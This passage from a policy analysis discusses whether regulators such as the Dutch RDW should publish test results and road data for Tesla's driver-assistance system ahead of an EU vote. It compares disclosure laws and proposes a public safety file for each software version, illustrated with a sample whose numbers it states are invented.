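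Within a week of the approval, ETSC had sent RDW nine questions, set out in *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026). It asked for evidence that FSD improves road safety more than the automatic braking and lane-keeping systems that EU law already requires. It also asked how well the car detects a driver holding a phone, whether RDW had tested the system at night, and how RDW had studied the risk that drivers come to trust the system too much after weeks or months. Another question was whether RDW had known about the US investigation into Teslas that ran red lights, and what had changed in the European version.

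RDW generally holds that the American and European versions are not comparable. If so, neither crashes nor miles driven in America can show whether the European version is safe. The European test results therefore matter more, because little other evidence about that version existed when RDW approved it.

Oliver Carsten, a professor of transport safety at the University of Leeds, told Reuters that he saw no reason why details of RDW's tests and the car's performance couldn't be public. He has helped write European rules on automated driving and works with ETSC as an expert. In June, ETSC (2026) urged transport ministers not to recognize the approval until someone other than the manufacturer had answered its questions in public.

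### The vote planned for December 15

The member states had not voted on FSD as of December 5, 2026, though their Technical Committee for Motor Vehicles had discussed it at two meetings. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the next meeting was postponed from December 1 to December 7 and then to December 15, and that its draft agenda is the first to mention a possible vote. *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (ETSC, 2026) criticizes the committee for meeting behind closed doors.

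Approval requires votes from at least 15 of the 27 EU countries, together representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population. Germany's transport minister supports it, and France's announced on December 4 that France would vote in favor. A rejection would invalidate the Dutch approval and the national approvals that followed, according to Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026). Jakobi reports in *Tesla Assisted Driving* that the European Commission still wants further safety changes before EU-wide approval.

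Tesla has already changed the system under pressure from France, Germany and others. It tightened the monitoring of drivers and renamed the product Tesla Assisted Driving. It also reduced how far a driver can let the car exceed the speed limit, from 50 percent to 10 percent. In a 30 km/h zone, that lowers the maximum speed from 45 km/h to 33 km/h.

Speeding shows what the public can contribute when it has the facts. In April, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the EU committee that FSD should not be approved unless Tesla removed the ability to ignore speed limits. The letter became public in June through a freedom-of-information request, as Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) describes. Anyone can understand a 50 percent speeding allowance and object to it, and disclosing it reveals nothing about Tesla's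 network to competitors.

### Is a test result a trade secret?

Under EU law, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it is valuable because it is secret, and its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it. A developer's weights, training recordings, scoring formula and network design can easily qualify. A rival that obtained them could save years of work.

By contrast, if RDW published a test result showing that the car stopped at 196 of 200 red lights in rain, a rival could not use that number to build a better network. Tesla might lose sales because customers would know more about the car, but not because a competitor had copied it. RDW has not explained how its conclusions about the system's performance could reveal anything commercially sensitive.

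Some material is neither clearly public nor clearly confidential. A developer may have needed years of driving to collect a full list of the scenarios it found difficult, and a detailed recording of a failure can reveal how far the cameras see. An authority can publish results by type of situation and keep the recordings and exact scenarios confidential.

European medicine regulation already separates results from design. The European Medicines Agency publishes reports of clinical trials, with some redactions, but companies can keep their manufacturing processes secret. Two drug companies sued to stop the agency from releasing study reports, and in 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled against both. The comparison isn't exact, because a different law governs documents held by a Dutch agency, but it undermines the idea that safety results are confidential because a company paid for the research.

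Companies might also tell regulators less if they expect disclosure. In a message of April 2025, for example, Tesla held back information until RDW clarified the matter. The risk is serious where companies share data voluntarily. But an authority that approves cars before sale can simply refuse approval until it receives the evidence.

RDW had another reason for silence while it was still assessing FSD. It explained in March that it normally doesn't comment on applications because the information is market-sensitive. That is sensible while a decision is pending and a rumor can move a company's share price, but the reason no longer applies once the authority has announced its decision.

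### Gaming, misreading and privacy

An authority has good reason to hide the scenarios of a future test from developers, but RDW has finished its tests for the April approval. It could publish the types of situation it tested and the number of failures without revealing the exact cases, even if it plans to reuse some of them.

The worry that people will misread raw data is well founded, as Waymo's federal crash reports show. But if an authority withholds the official data, the public has only the company's numbers. In September, Tesla announced that cars using FSD had driven more than 100 million km in five European countries with 12 collisions, compared with 627 for manually driven vehicles, according to Reuters' *Tesla touts European supervised self-driving safety data ahead of EU vote*. Readers can't meaningfully compare those counts without knowing how far the manually driven vehicles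 went. If they covered 5.2 billion km, the two rates would be the same. An authority can prevent most misreadings by publishing each count with its definition and the distance driven.

Privacy is the best argument for keeping some material from the public. The cars record faces, license plates and the streets where their owners live, and a camera inside tracks the driver's eyes. Even a written description of a crash can identify a victim in a small town. A national count of red-light violations doesn't raise these privacy problems. For individual crashes, an authority can publish the software version and what the car did without giving names or exact addresses.

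### What the law gives the public

Most laws on automated driving send evidence to an authority. The public receives much less.

| Law | Who receives the evidence | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom-of-information laws | Anyone who asks | Often letters and emails; agencies can withhold business information |
| EU vehicle approval | The approving authority, which shares some of it with other authorities | The decision, and whatever the authority chooses to explain |
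| EU AI Act | Nobody directly, for approved vehicles | Nothing directly |
| Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | The government and its approval authority | A regular government report on how authorized cars perform |
| US bills of 2026 | NHTSA | Nothing from the duty to have a safety case alone |
| California's rules | Two state agencies | Crash reports, mileage and approved operating conditions |

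Most of what outsiders know about the Dutch review came out through freedom-of-information laws. Reuters obtained hundreds of pages of emails from authorities in seven countries, but not the test results. Under the Dutch Open Government Act, officials must withhold company and manufacturing data that a business gave the government in confidence, whatever the public interest in releasing it. They must weigh that interest before withholding other competitively sensitive information. Results that RDW measured with its own equipment seem to belong in the second group because Tesla did not supply them, but RDW could argue that they reveal data that Tesla did supply.

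American law also favors companies that want to withhold information. Since a 2019 Supreme Court ruling, a company that wants to keep commercial information out of public records mainly has to show that it treats the information as private. It no longer has to show that disclosure would cause it substantial competitive harm. *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that when NHTSA sent Tesla 21 questions about how the Cybercab meets those standards, the public version of Tesla's answers contained no information.

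**The EU AI Act** leaves vehicles mostly to the vehicle-approval rules, even when a neural network does the driving. Its requirements for high-risk AI, such as those on training data, documentation and human oversight, do not apply directly to approved vehicles, but the Commission must take them into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Those requirements do not include the Act's public database of high-risk systems, so new vehicle rules could adopt all of them and still not require anything to be published.

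Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes it a crime for a company to give the authorities false safety information or to withhold safety information from them. It also requires the government to monitor whether authorized cars meet the safety principles and to report publicly. The report will be much more useful if it gives figures for each company and each version than if it gives one national total. The Act covers self-driving cars, so the report would not include a driver-supervised system like FSD (Supervised).

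Bills introduced in the US Congress in 2026, including the House's SELF DRIVE Act, would require developers of automated driving systems to have a safety case. This would improve on voluntary frameworks, because NHTSA could test the developer's argument against what happens on the road. But requiring developers to prepare a document for a regulator does not oblige them to publish it. A short amendment could require a public summary, which would add little work because the developer would already have written the full version.

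California gives the public the most information. For years, its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) has published permit holders' crash reports, their test mileage and the number of times a test driver took over. It also announces the areas, speeds and weather in which it lets a company operate. The state's Public Utilities Commission publishes data on robotaxi trips. In 2025 the DMV proposed adding a safety case to permit applications.

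After someone requested Waymo's California permit application, the company sued the state's DMV in January 2022 to keep parts of it secret, including details of how its cars handle certain situations and emergencies. A Sacramento judge sided with Waymo the following month. California's reporting rules also don't cover driver assistance, so they exclude the very large number of miles that Californians drive with FSD.

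### Four levels of access

Disclosure can differ by group, because each group needs enough information to do its own job and only some of those jobs require secret material.

| Who | What they can see | What they can do about red lights | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | Requirements, test results, road data, known defects | Compare the violation rate with the company's claim | None |
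| Vetted researchers | Records of individual events, with faces and plates blurred, and past test cases | Look for a pattern in the violations | A data agreement, and freedom to publish |
| Independent auditors | The full safety case, the simulator, training records and a way to run the network | Try new intersections and check the runtime guard | Confidentiality about the design, but not about their conclusions |
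| Regulators | Everything above, plus raw logs and the exact weights on request | Replay a crash with the version that was driving | Legal powers and penalties |

Researchers already work with sensitive driving data in this way. SHRP2, the American collection of crashes and near-crashes, includes video of people at the wheel. Researchers must sign an agreement to use the data and go to a secure facility to view any video that identifies people. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a national regulator decides which researchers qualify for access to data from large online platforms. Developers of self-driving cars should not choose which researchers get access to their data either, because they could turn away their critics.

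Auditors need a similar protection. An auditor who can see everything but needs the company's permission to publish doubts is of little use to the public. The contract should let the company remove design details from the report, but not findings. For example, if the auditor concludes that the guard fails whenever the network misses a red light, the public needs to know that but doesn't need to see the design diagram.

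If a regulator lacks the staff to replay a crash or run a car's neural network, vetted researchers could do some of this work, as long as the regulator chooses the questions.

### A public file for one software version

The file below shows what the first level could look like for one version of a driverless taxi. The company, the version and all the numbers in the middle column are invented. The last column lists the closest equivalent that a developer, regulator or independent tester already publishes.

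| Item | Entry for version 8.2 | Already public somewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 8.2, in 1,000 taxis from March 1 to April 14 | Partly. Tesla's release notes name versions, but the company redacts them in federal crash reports |
| Required behavior | The front bumper stays behind the line while the signal is red, unless an officer waves the car on. At most one violation per million approaches | Partly. Tesla published its seven rolling-stop conditions in a recall. Britain's draft principles contain no numbers |
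| Operational design domain | City streets up to 45 mph, day and night, in rain but not snow. No streets with temporary signals | Yes. California announces approved areas, speeds and weather |
| Tests and failures | Simulated approaches to permanent signals: 3.2 million, no failures. To temporary signals: 2,000, with 31 failures, 4 of them new since version 8.1. Track approaches: 240, no failures | Partly. RDW gives totals without failures. Euro NCAP and johanna.be publish results of their own tests |
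| Safety case and the assessor's doubts | The claim holds if the cars avoid temporary signals. The assessor doubts that they always can, because the company updates its map of roadworks only once a day | Partly. Waymo publishes its method, but not the full case |
| Road record | 6.75 million miles and 5 injury crashes, or 0.74 per million miles (95% interval 0.24 to 1.73). 2.25 million approaches to red lights and 3 violations, or 1.3 per million (0.3 to 3.9) | Partly. Waymo publishes miles and crashes for all versions together |
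| Known defects | The car can miss temporary signals. Two of the three violations happened at roadworks that were not yet on the map. Repair planned for version 8.3 | Partly. NHTSA publishes recall reports, and comma.ai lists openpilot's limitations |

At one violation per million approaches, the fleet would run 2.25 red lights on average over this period, so three is unremarkable. A journalist would find more to report in the other rows. Tests had shown that the network fails at temporary signals, so the company kept the cars away from them, but the assessor had doubted that the map was current enough for this. Two of the three violations then happened when an out-of-date map let cars reach temporary signals. The city could send the company its roadworks schedule every hour, or ask it to suspend service near roadworks until version 8.3 is ready.

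None of the entries reveals a weight, a training recording or a line of code. The row on failures is probably the riskiest for the company, because a rival could quote the 31 failures in an advertisement. A regulator can reduce that risk by requiring the same file, with the same definitions, from every developer. Otherwise a company that tests how its cars handle temporary signals and reports the failures looks worse than one that never ran the tests.

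A file for driver assistance would need two more rows. One would show how often drivers took over per thousand miles, and how many of those takeovers probably prevented a crash or a violation. The other would show how well the car detects that a driver has stopped paying attention. Without them, the public couldn't tell whether a good road record was due mostly to the drivers.

Someone also has to be accountable for the file, so a named executive could sign it and face penalties like those in the British Act for any false statements. The regulator could check a few entries against its own records each year. The developer would issue a new file with every version that changes how the car drives, even if that version's road record starts at zero miles. Old files should stay online so people can see whether a defect listed in March was still there in June.

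For FSD, RDW could fill in much of the row on tests without asking Tesla, because it carried out more than 1,000 test runs itself and presumably recorded how many the car failed.
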